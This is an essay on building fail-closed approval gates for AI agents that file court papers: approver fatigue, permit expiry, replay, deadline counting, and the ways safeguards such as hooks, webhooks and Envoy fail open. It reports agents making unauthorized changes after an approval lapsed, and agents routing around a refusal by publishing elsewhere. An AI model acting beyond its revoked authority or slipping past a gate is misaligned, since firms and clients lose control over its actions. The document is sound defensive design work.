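For most missing facts, the gate can send a request directly to a member of the firm. If the client's consent to a settlement is missing, the request goes to the client through the responsible lawyer, because the client needs the lawyer's explanation as well as a way to respond.

The approver should see:

- the final document, with changes since the last version they approved
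- the recipient, and what the action will do
- how the firm could reverse it, if at all
- which fact is missing, and where the gate looked for it
- when the request expires.

Approving and refusing should take equal effort, and there should be a way to ask a question without doing either.

It's less obvious whether the approver should see the agent's reasons, which the gate doesn't use. Anthropic also keeps the agent's messages from its classifier, and in its tests the classifier did worse when it was given those messages and the results of the agent's tools. The tests didn't involve partners, but a fluent explanation could plausibly mislead a busy person too. The firm could show the records first and put the agent's explanation behind a separate click.

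Each approver needs a stand-in with the same authority, whom the firm names in advance. Another partner on the case can stand in for the responsible partner. Someone at the firm can stand in for the client on a settlement only if the client has given that person authority to settle. If neither the approver nor a stand-in answers, the gate keeps blocking the action. The next section covers what to do if a deadline is approaching.

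The gate also needs a limit on repeated requests, because an agent that keeps rewording a refused request may eventually get approval from someone in a hurry. Anthropic's coding agent stops and asks the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. If no user is present, the process ends.

### Whether people read what they approve

All of this achieves little if approvers click without reading, and some certainly do. Lawyers had this habit long before AI agents. In *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement*, Richmond (2025) observes that lawyers often sign court papers without considering what the signature means.

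The often-quoted figure that users approve 93% of AI agents' permission prompts comes from the same Anthropic post about its coding agent. The post gives no sample size or period for the figure. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the rate at 97%. Neither figure proves that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

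Anthropic's controlled experiment is better evidence. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

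The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers approved and missed six that the testers caught. If both had reviewed every command and either could have blocked it, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

The company that reported these results was explaining why it had replaced most permission prompts with its own classifier. The testers also had little to lose and were working on code that wasn't theirs. A partner whose name goes on a motion has more reason to read it, and a lawyer can judge a motion more easily than a hurried programmer can judge a line of code. I expect partners to do better than 13.6%, but nobody seems to have measured this.

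Older research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output, supports the same conclusion. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave people a simulated flying task, with or without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was highly reliable but not perfect. People who had it missed events that it didn't flag, and followed its wrong advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it. People without the computer did better on the monitoring task.

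An approver who sees four green ticks from the gate may conclude that someone has already checked the motion, although none of the ticks covers its arguments or citations. The approval screen should state plainly what the gate has not checked.

### Remedies for careless approval

Asking less often is the most obvious remedy, but it is not enough. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment supports asking less often, although testers may also have paid less attention because they were tired, and even 17% is a very poor result. What the prompt covers also matters. Anthropic's users reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Plans may give people more to disagree with, and rejecting one may only mean asking for a change. Even so, the difference is large enough to favour asking a partner once about a complete filing, rather than separately about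 opening the account, uploading the motion and attaching each exhibit.

Automated checks should run before a person reviews the work. Software can compare case numbers and look for citations that do not exist, so the lawyer can focus on what needs judgment. The classifier's 89% shows how much a machine can catch when the danger is visible in the command. But a classifier cannot replace the partner, because it cannot supply the authorization that Rule 5(d)(3)(C) requires. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

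Adding a second approver may not prevent more errors. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews on simulated flying tasks were just as likely as individuals to miss events that the computer had not flagged and to follow its wrong advice. Two partners who look at the same screen may each assume that the other has read the motion. A second approver is more useful if they check something different, as when the client confirms the settlement figure and the lawyer confirms the wording of the agreement.

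The same study found that training people about automation bias reduced the second kind of error, following bad advice, but not the first. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), another experiment by the team, found that people made fewer errors when they knew they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. This is encouraging for law, where a named person already answers for each filing. The approval screen can remind the partner of this responsibility by stating what the signature certifies.

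Some firms may prefer to make approvers complete a step such as typing the case number or scrolling to the last page. There seems to be no good evidence that this works for legal documents, and the details on the portal's screen did not prevent the mistake in *Williams*. Confirming citations one by one is more promising because it requires the lawyer to open each source, though a lawyer can tick those boxes carelessly too.

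A firm can measure how often its approvers miss errors by copying Anthropic's experiment. The gate would occasionally send an approver a request with a planted error, such as the wrong defendant, and would block the action even if the approver accepted it. If a partner approves three of these in a row, the firm probably should not rely on that partner alone to check a settlement.

### When the user has no lawyer

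Under Rule 11, people who represent themselves sign their own papers and make the same certification as a lawyer. If they use an AI filing agent, the same person gives both the client's consent and the signer's approval, and may have no way to judge whether the filing makes legal sense.

Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* describes a lawsuit that shows how this could go wrong. In March 2026, the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI for $10.3 million over the case of Graciela Dela Torre, who had permanently settled a disability claim in January 2024. Nippon Life alleges that she later uploaded her lawyer's correspondence to ChatGPT, which encouraged her distrust of him. She dismissed him, tried to reopen the case and filed dozens of motions that, according to the essay, courts found served no legitimate purpose. Nippon Life claims, among other things, that OpenAI interfered with the settlement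 and practised law without a licence. It is for the court to decide what ChatGPT told her and whether OpenAI is liable for it.

The essay argues that the case is really about a defective product. It calls for fixed rules that stop AI systems from giving legal conclusions about a particular user's situation, but acknowledges that no court has yet applied product liability to generative AI in this way. Such rules would be hard to write, because the line between general information and advice depends on context. They would also deny help to people who cannot afford a lawyer.

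A gate on filings is a more modest measure. It would not have applied here because, on this account, ChatGPT drafted the motions and Dela Torre filed them. Even if an agent had filed them, checks on the person, the case and her consent would have passed, since she was the right person in the right case and wanted to file. The gate could have detected that the case was closed, but federal Rule 60(b) allows a party to ask a court to reopen a final judgment, so refusing every filing in a closed case would block some legitimate ones. The gate also lacks a reviewer for the filings it escalates. Court clerks can't fill that role because they may not give legal advice. A legal aid office could review the filing, as could a lawyer whom the user pays for that task alone. Model Rule 1.2(c) permits this limited arrangement with a lawyer if the limit is reasonable and the client gives informed consent.

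In England, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) announced in 2025 that it had authorized Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help small and medium-sized businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims process. According to the SRA, Garfield takes a step only if the client has approved it, and the system may not propose case law, because models often invent it. Named solicitors are accountable for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry insurance. The SRA also sought assurance about confidentiality, conflicts of interest and quality checks.

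Founder Philip Young told Law Gazette that Garfield drafts a letter and sends it to the client to check. Young planned to monitor all the documents at first and later move to "risk-based sampling", according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*. Once sampling began, the client would still approve every step, but a solicitor would see only some of the documents. The SRA's *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)* names Young as both head of legal practice and head of finance and administration, so the firm would need a stand-in whenever he is away.

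Client approval works fairly well for unpaid invoices, because the business knows what it delivered and whether the customer paid. It would be much weaker protection for a notice of appeal, where the client would have to judge whether the court had made a legal error.

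## Checking timing, and what to do when a deadline is near

A client who approves a notice of appeal on Monday can change their mind on Tuesday, and the right to appeal can expire on Wednesday. The gate therefore checks whether its facts are still current when the filing goes out and whether the law allows the action on that date.

### Facts that change after the gate has checked them

Some time always passes between the gate's verdict and the filing. If the client withdraws consent in that interval, the filing still goes ahead on an outdated verdict. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use fault. In the classic version, a program checks that a user may open a file, the user swaps in a different file, and the program opens the replacement.

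AI agents lengthen the gap between a check and the action because the model needs time to produce each step. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 multi-step tasks for agents that handle banking, travel, messages and office work. They judged that 56 of the tasks included a step that relied on an earlier reading that might be out of date. Rewriting the prompts to discourage such plans hardly helped, reducing the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. Merging the check and the action into one tool worked much better, cutting the average gap in the messaging tasks from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

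An agent that files through a court's web page has a similar problem, because the page can change between when the agent looks at it and when it clicks. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, found this weakness across ten open-source browser agents. Their remedy is to inspect the page again just before the click, which shortens the gap from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second. They also warn that an agent that keeps retrying with an expired one-time code can lock itself out, which would be serious on the last day for an appeal. A July review, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), counted only these two studies of the gap between checking and acting.

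Approvals go out of date in the same way. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) collected 17 published security fixes for three agent products. Five of the fixes addressed cases where an approval stayed valid after something it depended on had changed, such as a script that someone rewrote after the user approved it.

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether models notice such changes. Five models carried out tasks under a prompt that allowed each change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the test withdrew the approval or altered one of those conditions. The agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for checking the current status. The table shows how many of 36 runs ended with an unauthorized change:

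| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |

The totals for Fable are lower because its provider refused some of the requests. The first column is partly unfair to the models, since they could not see some of the changes. The last column is more worrying, because Sonnet could have checked the status at any time but did so after the change in only 12 of 36 runs. When the service itself rechecked authority in the same step as the change, no unauthorized change went through.

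### Permits that expire

After an allow verdict, the gate issues a permit. For the sanctions motion, it might look like this:

```
allows:    one filing, identified by the hash of the exact request
issued:    24 March 2026, 10:15:00
expires:   24 March 2026, 10:17:00
epoch:     12
nonce:     a random number, valid once
```

The expiry time limits how long an old verdict can do harm. Santos-Grueiro proves a bound for permits that pass between two computers. If a permit lasts τ seconds and each computer's clock is within ε seconds of the true time, nobody can use the permit more than τ + 2ε seconds after it is issued. For a two-minute permit and clocks accurate to within one second, the limit is 122 seconds. Until then, someone may still be able to use the permit even if the approval behind it no longer holds.

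The epoch narrows this gap. It is a version number for the agent's authority, as described in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*. If the client dismisses the firm at 10:15:40, the firm raises the number from 12 to 13, and the enforcement point rejects any permit that still has the old number. But a matching epoch does not prove that the partner's approval of this motion still stands, so the enforcement point has to check the approval separately.

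A permit can expire after two minutes because software issues it without interrupting anyone. Approvals from people have to last longer because people who are asked too often grant broad "remember my approval" permissions, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns.

### Replay

The nonce prevents replay, which is the reuse of an old permit. The enforcement point records each nonce it accepts and rejects any permit whose nonce it has already recorded.

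This protection fails if the gate will issue a second permit for the same approval. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested agents from three model families on 282 high-risk actions, leaving the result of each action unclear. In 39.8% of the 10,152 runs, the agent proposed the same action again. The rate was 58.0% when the confirmation had been lost, and 24.0% after a restart or a handover to another agent. A system that tracked only which tokens had been used issued a new one every time.

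The remedy is to apply the limit to each approval instead of each permit. If the partner's approval covers b filings, the gate keeps a permanent record of how many permits it has issued under that approval and never issues more than b. For a sanctions motion, b is 1. The record has to survive a crash, and the gate has to recognize the same filing even if the agent describes it differently.

### A second check at the moment of filing

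Just before submission, the enforcement point verifies the permit and rereads whatever could have changed, including the approval, the revocation list, the docket and the clock. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, his monitor added less than a millisecond on average, so the delay is no reason to skip the second check.

The facts must be current and must also belong together. Santos-Grueiro's rule is that a single approval must satisfy every condition. Suppose one partner approves version 7 of a motion. The associate then produces version 8, which a second partner approves and later rejects. If a gate checks separately whether any approval is still in force and whether any approval names the current version, version 8 will pass both checks, even though the only approval still in force is for version 7.

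Even a careful second check leaves a short gap before the action. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) says that checking the permit, using it up and performing the irreversible action must happen as one indivisible step, unless the recipient redeems the permit before acting. A law firm can do neither when filing with a court, because it does not control the court's filing system and that system does not recognize the firm's permits. If a client withdraws consent while the document is uploading, the withdrawal will come too late, as it would if a paralegal were filing it.

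Long actions need more than one check. A firm might spend two hours uploading 5,000 documents to an opponent, and a judge could halt the disclosure after the first hour. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) found that in simulated robot tasks, checks made only before an action detected none of the violations that arose during it, while continuous monitoring detected 61.3%. A gate can approximate continuous monitoring by dividing the disclosure into small batches and requiring a permit for each.

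### The sanctions motion and the 21 days

Rule 11(c)(2) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure gives the opponent a safe harbor of 21 days after service of a sanctions motion, or another period the court sets, to withdraw or correct the challenged paper. In the text that the Eighth Circuit quotes, the motion "must not be filed or be presented to the court" if the opponent does so in that time. Until the period ends, nobody can know whether the opponent will use it. Judge Hamilton (2017), in *Robert Riffner v. PNC Bank, National Association*, calls the served motion a warning shot and says that the party may file it only after the 21 days have passed.

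Rule 6(a)(1) explains how to count. As reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, it has three steps:

1. Leave out the day of the event that starts the period.
2. Count every day after that, including weekends and holidays.
3. Include the last day, but if it is a Saturday, Sunday or legal holiday, continue to the next day that is none of these.

The example works out as follows:

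| Date in 2026 | Day | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 2 March | Not counted | The party serves the motion |
| Tuesday 3 March | 1 | The count begins |
| Friday 20 March | 18 | The agent tries to file, and the gate refuses |
| Monday 23 March | 21 | The opponent can still withdraw the paper |
| Tuesday 24 March | | The gate can allow the filing |

A gate that added 21 days and allowed filing on 23 March would be a day early, because the opponent has the whole of that day. If service had been on Saturday 28 February or Sunday 1 March, day 21 would have fallen on a weekend and the period would still have run to Monday 23 March.

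The timing also depends on how the motion was served. Rule 6(d) adds three days after service by mail but not after electronic service, according to Florida Justice's *R. Civ. P. 6*. If the motion went by mail, a cautious gate would add those days, so the period would end on Thursday 26 March and filing would be possible on Friday 27 March. Under Rule 5(b)(2)(E), emailing a paper counts as service only if the recipient has agreed to this in writing. Without a record of that agreement, the gate has no reliable starting date, and the timing check returns "unknown".

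On 24 March, the gate must still search the docket for a withdrawal, a correction or an order setting a different period. If it finds none, timing is true. The refusal on 20 March should have given the agent this date. Xu and colleagues found that agents safely completed 9 of 100 tasks after an unexplained refusal, 37 when the refusal included structured reasons, and 55 when those reasons also guided a new plan.

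Filing early can cost money. In a bankruptcy case reproduced by Syfert, the judge denied a sanctions motion because the party had not served it 21 days before filing, and ordered that party to pay the other side's fees for opposing it. On appeal, the district court added that the motion had also come too late, because the case was already over. Waiting can therefore be risky too, so if the main case is about to end, the gate should alert the partner on 20 March.

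### Actions barred by a stay

A stay is a legal halt to a case. Some stays are ordered by the judge and appear on the docket, but others take effect automatically. For example, when a company files for bankruptcy, federal law immediately stops most lawsuits against it, even if the judges in those lawsuits don't know about the filing.

The gate therefore has to search the national index of bankruptcy cases for the opponent's name. If it finds a match, it should mark timing as "unknown" and send the question to a lawyer, because two companies can have similar names and the stay has exceptions. The lawyer also has to decide how the stay affects any deadlines, since a stay that stops the client from filing may not stop the client's time from running.

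### The notice of appeal

In the second example, a court entered judgment in a private civil case on Monday 2 March. Rule 4(a)(1)(A), in the Fourth Circuit's *Federal and Local Rules of Appellate Procedure* (2026), gives a party 30 days after entry to file a notice of appeal. The counting method is the same, so day 30 is Wednesday 1 April. The limit would be 60 days if the federal government were a party. For electronic filing, the last day normally ends at midnight in the court's time zone, so a firm in Los Angeles filing in New York has to finish by 9 p.m. Pacific time.

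Filing a notice of appeal early is much less risky than filing a sanctions motion early. If a party files the notice after the judge announces a decision but before the clerk enters it, Rule 4(a)(2) treats the notice as filed on the day of entry. Under Rule 3(a)(2), reproduced in the University of Iowa's *Title II. Appeal From a Judgment or Order of a District Court*, an appeal remains valid if the party files the notice on time but misses another step, although the court may still dismiss it. A client who later decides against appealing can ask the court to dismiss the appeal.

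By contrast, the rules offer only two ways around lateness. Under Rule 4(a)(5), the party can ask the district court for an extension, but must do so by 1 May and show excusable neglect or good cause. The new deadline can be no later than 1 May or 14 days after the judge's order, whichever comes later. If the judge granted the request on 20 May, the party could have until 3 June. Under Rule 4(a)(6), the court can reopen the time for 14 days, but only for a party that did not receive proper notice of the judgment within 21 days. A firm whose gate was out of order did receive that notice, so it cannot use this rule.

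The first route is also uncertain, because federal courts judging excusable neglect consider whether the party controlled the cause of the delay, and a firm chose and runs its own gate. A breakdown at the firm does not extend the time the way one at the clerk's office can.

The Supreme Court enforced the limit strictly in Bowles v. Russell (2007). A district judge had reopened the time to appeal but gave Keith Bowles 17 days instead of the 14 allowed by the rule. Bowles filed after the 14 days had passed but within the 17. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the court of appeals had no power to hear the case. In Hamer v. Neighborhood Housing Services of Chicago (2017), it held that missing a limit found only in the court's rules, such as the cap on the length of an extension, does not remove that power. But the basic 30-day deadline is also set by statute, so Hamer does not apply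 to a party who misses it.

The gate would normally treat a judge's order on the docket as authoritative, but Bowles shows why it should also calculate an appeal deadline from the rule. If the two dates differ, the gate should use the earlier one and tell a lawyer about the difference. For a waiting period, it should use the later date if, for example, it cannot determine whether the party served the sanctions motion by mail or electronically.

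The same caution applies to motions that can restart the appeal period, such as a request for a new trial. Under Rule 4(a)(4), they do so only if the party files them within the time the rules allow. The gate should keep 1 April on its calendar until a lawyer confirms a later date.

### When refusing costs more than a mistake

Suppose the agent tries to file the notice at 11 p.m. on 1 April, and the system that stores client approvals is down. Consent is "unknown" and the partner does not answer, so the gate blocks the filing. An hour later, the client has probably lost the right to appeal, even if they signed their consent three weeks earlier.

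This is the most serious objection to refusing by default. Saltzer and Schroeder relied on users to complain about wrongful refusals, but a complaint made at 11 p.m. on the last day comes too late to help. Santos-Grueiro calls an action his system withholds a "safe non-completion". That is a fair label for a software release, but not for this notice of appeal.

A simple calculation shows when refusal is the greater risk. Let p be the probability that the action is wrong, C_wrong the cost of carrying out a wrong action, and C_refuse the cost of refusing a right one. On average, acting costs p × C_wrong and refusing costs (1 − p) × C_refuse. The two are equal at

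p* = C_refuse / (C_refuse + C_wrong)

so p* is the highest tolerable chance that the action is wrong. The costs below are illustrative and have no units:

| Action | C_refuse | C_wrong | p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting a settlement offer that stays open for a month | 1 | 100 | 1/101, or about 1% |
| Filing the notice of appeal three weeks early | 1 | 5 | 1/6, or about 17% |
| Filing the notice of appeal in the last hour | 100 | 5 | 100/105, or about 95% |

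With these costs, a firm should not accept the settlement if there is more than a 1% chance that the client has not agreed. In the last hour before the appeal deadline, it should file unless it is almost sure that the notice is wrong. Only the cost of refusal differs between the second and third rows, because three weeks earlier the agent could have tried again the next morning with the same notice.

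The formula is useful to the partners who write the gate's rules because it identifies the few actions that need a fallback before the deadline arrives. The gate itself should not run the formula. Nobody knows p for a particular filing, and letting a model estimate it would bring back scoring systems that allow strong points to offset a failed check. The formula also cannot justify an action that the law or the client forbids. If the client has said not to appeal, the appeal should not be filed, whatever the value of p*.

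### How often outages would block a filing

A gate that needs several services to answer will be unavailable more often than any one of them. Suppose it depends on five: the identity service, the matter register, the approval system, the docket and the gate's own software. If each works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, all five work for

0.999⁵ ≈ 0.995

or 99.5% of the time. In a 720-hour month, the gate would refuse everything for about 3.6 hours. A single service would account for only 0.72 hours.

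Most of those refusals would do no harm, because the agent could file later the same day. Refusals are dangerous when there is no time for another attempt. If a firm always filed in the last few minutes, roughly one notice in 200 would run into an outage. Services that share a network or a supplier tend to fail together. That reduces the total hours lost, but the approval system, email and phones may all be down when someone tries to reach the partner.

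### Protecting the deadline without opening the gate

The first measure is early escalation. When judgment appears on the docket, the gate calculates the appeal deadline and immediately sends a request for any missing consent, instead of waiting for the agent's request to file. It notifies more people as the date approaches. This will interrupt lawyers sometimes, including about appeals that no client wants, and too many interruptions will lead them to approve requests carelessly. The gate remains fail closed because it blocks the filing until it receives the missing consent.

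The firm can also leave itself time to file by setting its own deadline several days before the court's. A one-week margin nearly eliminates the danger from a four-hour outage. The main drawback for a short document like a notice of appeal is that the client has less time to decide, but losing a week of drafting time is a bigger drawback for a long brief. This approach also keeps the gate fail-closed, because the margin changes only when the agent tries to file.

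A human filing route lets a lawyer file without going through the gate. It must work without the firm's network, the approval system or the agent, so the lawyer needs their own court login, a device that generates the login codes, a separate internet connection and a copy of the notice. The firm also has to keep someone available and rehearse the procedure. A filing made this way loses the gate's protection, and a tired person can choose the wrong case, as happened at Vardags.

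The gate stays fail-closed for the agent only if the agent cannot reach this route. In Santos-Grueiro's coding tests, three of the models were refused after an approval had silently lapsed. In 11 of 12 runs they published to a second location instead, as their instructions permitted. This did no harm because the second location had its own approval, but a lawyer's login left open on a shared computer would have no such protection.

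Finally, the client and the partner can approve a narrow action in advance. On 13 March, for instance, they could approve filing this exact notice in this case between 25 March and 1 April, unless either of them withdraws approval. The gate keeps a signed copy, so it can confirm consent even if the approval system later fails. However, circumstances can change, and the client may forget the instruction.

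Advance approval keeps the gate closed to every other action, but the client may withdraw that approval. If the gate cannot reach the list of withdrawn approvals on 1 April, refusing to file risks the appeal, while filing risks ignoring a client who changed their mind. If it files, the gate fails open on whether the approval was withdrawn. A firm that wants this exception should get the client's written agreement, and the gate should still require the other checks to succeed. Otherwise the firm should leave the filing to a person.

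For the example, the four measures fit together like this:

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 3 March | The gate records 1 April as the deadline and asks the partner to consult the client |
| Friday 13 March | The client and the partner approve the exact notice in advance |
| Wednesday 25 March | The agent files on the firm's own deadline |
| Friday 27 March | If the notice is still not on the docket, the gate alerts the partner and the stand-in |
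| Tuesday 31 March | A lawyer files through the human route, with a day to spare |

Letting the gate fail open for all notices of appeal in the last few hours would switch off the checks exactly when they could not get an answer, and an attacker or a badly designed agent could exploit this by waiting. Some firms may still prefer this exception, which is defensible because p* is 95% and an unwanted notice usually does little damage. But in a firm with several lawyers, the human route protects the appeal just as well. A sole practitioner who falls ill on 31 March may have nobody to use that route, so the advance approval and the earlier filing date matter most for them.

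## What makes the gate fail closed

A firm that decides against failing open still has to make its software behave that way when something breaks. The property it needs is that no high-risk action takes effect without a valid permit for that exact action, whatever else has failed. For every high-risk action a and every time t:

effect(a, t) ⇒ there is a permit p such that issued(p), covers(p, a), unexpired(p, t) and unused(p, t)

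The arrow means that the left side can be true only if the right side is true.

Whether a gate fails closed depends on what reaches the court. If the gate returns "refuse" and another program files the motion anyway, the gate has not failed closed. Das (2026) makes the same distinction in *Computation Is Not Authority*, where a firewall or policy engine counts as the final checkpoint only if nothing can complete the action without passing its check. The paper is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). The IETF has not endorsed it, and Das, an independent inventor, has patent applications pending on related ideas.

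A fail-closed gate blocks each action until its permit arrives, so the action stays blocked even when a failure nobody foresaw prevents the permit from being issued. This does not guarantee that legitimate work gets done, since an unplugged gate also fails closed, provided that nothing can be filed without it. It also does not guarantee that a permit should have been issued, because the gate may have relied on a wrong date of service.

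### Why a "deny" setting is not enough

Many products have a setting that tells them to deny a request when a check fails. The setting helps only if the software recognizes the failure. Suppose a programmer gives the gate's four checks this rule:

```
if any check is FALSE:
    return REFUSE
return ALLOW
```

It looks strict, and it refuses every request that the records contradict. The trouble comes from checks that return "unknown":

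| Answers from the four checks | Combinations | Correct rule | Rule above |
|---|---|---|---|
| All true | 1 | Allow | Allow |
| No false, at least one unknown | 15 | Escalate, or refuse if nobody can supply the facts | Allow |
| At least one false | 65 | Refuse | Refuse |

The short rule allows 16 of the 81 combinations, and in 15 of those at least one check went unanswered. With a fifth check, the short rule would allow 32 combinations, while the correct rule would still allow only one.

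This mistake can go unnoticed for a long time. The two rules agree whenever every check returns true or false, so tests that use only those values give the same results for both. Suppose each check returns no result once in 1,000 requests, independently of the others. Of every 10,000 requests that should pass, the short rule would allow about 40 despite a missing result. Because those requests are legitimate, nobody would complain, and the firm would discover the fault only when a bad request coincided with an outage.

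The fault is common enough that the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software weaknesses, lists it as CWE-636, "Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')". The 2025 edition of the OWASP Top 10, a widely used list of web application security risks, includes it under a new category for mishandled errors and other exceptional conditions.

### What existing products do when a check fails

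XACML, an OASIS standard language for access rules, distinguishes between "no" and "no answer". The service that evaluates the rules can return "Permit", "Deny", "Indeterminate" or "NotApplicable". "Indeterminate" means the service could not evaluate the request, for example because of missing information or a network error. "NotApplicable" means it has no policy for the request. A newer OASIS draft keeps the same four results.

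The effect of each result depends on the type of enforcement point:

| Result | Base | Deny-biased | Permit-biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Deny | Deny | Deny | Deny |
| Indeterminate | Undefined | Deny | Allow |
| NotApplicable | Undefined | Deny | Allow |

A legal gate needs deny-biased enforcement. The gate can still escalate requests, because the standard allows a deny-biased enforcement point to consult another decision service or resubmit the request.

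Even deny-biased enforcement can let a bad request through. By default, XACML treats missing information as an empty list instead of an error. Suppose one rule denies a filing if the client's record contains a withdrawal of consent, and another permits filings that a partner has approved. If the withdrawal field is missing, the denial rule checks an empty list and doesn't apply. The approval rule still does, so the enforcement point receives an ordinary "Permit". To prevent this, the rule writer has to set the MustBePresent option to "true", which makes the missing field produce "Indeterminate". The response can then name the missing information so the gate can request it. OASIS warns that supplying it may not be enough to satisfy the policy, which is another reason to run all the checks again after a person answers.

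Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers, lets outside services check proposed changes, which Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* calls admission webhooks. If a webhook doesn't work, a setting named failurePolicy determines whether the change is rejected ("Fail") or allowed ("Ignore"). "Fail" is the default according to Notist's *The Wonders and Woes of Webhooks*, a set of conference slides, but software installed on top of Kubernetes can use "Ignore" instead. KEDA, a tool that adjusts computing capacity, registers its webhooks with "Ignore", according to the version 2.13 documentation in *Admission Webhooks*. The sample settings in caas-team's *webhookController.mutatingWebhookConfiguration* combine "Ignore" with a ten-second timeout, so if the webhook hung, the change would go through after ten seconds.

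An administrator who knew only the platform's default would be wrong about both tools. The Notist slides also include a webhook that skips one group of system components. Kubernetes never calls the webhook for those components, so "Fail" has no effect on them.

Envoy, a proxy that passes network requests between programs, can check each one with an outside authorization service. The failure_mode_allow setting controls whether requests go through when that service fails. A sample configuration in Envoy's *External Authorization* sets it to "false" and gives the service a quarter of a second to respond. Higress' *External Authentication* documents a gateway with the same setting, which defaults to "false". If an administrator changes it to "true", the gateway accepts requests even when it cannot reach the service or the service reports an internal error.

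Letting requests through when the authorization check fails is risky if an attacker can cause the errors. A security advisory on GitHub describes how outsiders could make Envoy send invalid requests to the authorization service. With failure_mode_allow set to "true", the resulting errors let them bypass the check.

A coding agent's hook can fail in a similar way. According to Anthropic's 2025 documentation for Claude Code, a hook blocked a tool call by returning exit code 2 when it finished. Any other nonzero code counted as a non-blocking error, and the call went ahead. A Python script that crashes normally returns 1, so a gate written as such a hook could refuse premature motions for months, then let everything through after an update that made it crash. The programmer can make the hook return 2 on any unexpected error, but this does not help if the agent's software never starts the hook.

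### Failures and the gate's response

The table lists nine situations that a firm should plan for.

| Situation | A gate that fails open | A gate that fails closed |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Files after waiting long enough | Refuses, and lets the agent ask again |
| Crash | Leaves the agent free to file without it | Leaves the agent with no way to file |
| Missing field | Reads a blank as "no objection" | Marks the check as unknown |
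| Unknown action type | Treats the action as routine | Puts the action in the highest class |
| No matching rule | Allows what no rule forbids | Refuses what no rule permits |
| Stale policy | Keeps using the last rules it received | Stops issuing permits when the rules are too old |
| Full approval queue | Approves or skips the overflow | Keeps holding every action and alerts the firm |
| Unavailable log | Files now and records it later | Issues no permit until it has saved the record |
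| Emergency override | Switches itself off | Issues one permit on a named person's authority |

Stale policies are easy to overlook because the gate appears to work normally. California's SB 574, for example, takes effect on 1 January 2027. A gate that lost contact with the firm's rule server in December would keep filing papers in California courts without requiring a lawyer to confirm the citations. The firm can give each set of rules a maximum age, such as 24 hours, after which the gate issues no more permits. An outage of the rule server could then block filings too, so the gate should alert someone well before the limit. Das also wants permits to expire when a relevant rule changes, so a permit issued at 23:59 on 31 December would be invalid a minute later.

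A full approval queue can block legitimate work. An agent stuck in a loop might send a partner 200 requests about one case, making it easy to miss a request to file a notice of appeal in another. Refusing new requests keeps the gate closed, but the second client could lose the chance to appeal. A separate limit for each case works better, because a fault in one case then uses up only that case's share of the queue.

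The log needs to work before the action goes ahead, because the firm can't show who authorized an unrecorded filing. Das requires the gate to save its evidence before it releases any authority to act, or in the same step. XACML can impose a similar rule through obligations, which are tasks attached to a decision. If "Permit" comes with an obligation to write a log entry, the enforcement point may allow the action only if it can write the entry. However, a permit-biased enforcement point has to deny a request only if it can carry out any obligations attached to the denial. Read literally, this means it could allow an action that should have been denied if the denial requires a log entry and the log is broken.

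### Emergency overrides

At some point, a partner will need to file while part of the gate is down. Suppose the approval system fails on the afternoon of 24 March, when the sanctions motion is ready and the main case is about to end. The quickest remedy is a switch that turns the gate off, but using it also removes the checks from every other case in the firm, and whoever turned the gate off may forget to turn it back on.

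A safer override produces a permit for one filing. The partner keeps a small signing device that does not depend on the approval system. The device displays the action, the matter and the hash of the motion, and the partner signs them. The enforcement point accepts the signature for that filing only, and only for a few minutes. The gate remains fail-closed because the motion still cannot reach the court without a permit. Hospitals have a similar override called "break-glass" access, which lets a doctor open a restricted record in an emergency and logs the access for later review.

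The override should be able to supply a missing answer but never change a "no" to a "yes". If the system fails to return an approval, the partner can sign for it. If the docket shows that the opponent has withdrawn the challenged paper, the gate should stay closed even if the partner signs. A lawyer who is sure the docket is wrong can still file by hand through the separate human route.

The agent must not be able to reach the signing device. Someone other than the partner should review each override on the next working day. For a sole practitioner, a written note of the reason for the override is a poor but workable substitute. Frequent overrides usually mean that one of the gate's services needs repair.

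Administrators can also create an override without realizing it by disabling a check during maintenance. Envoy keeps separate counts of the requests it allowed because its authorization filter was disabled and those it allowed because of errors. On the route to a court's filing system, both counts should stay at zero, and the firm can set an alarm for any increase.
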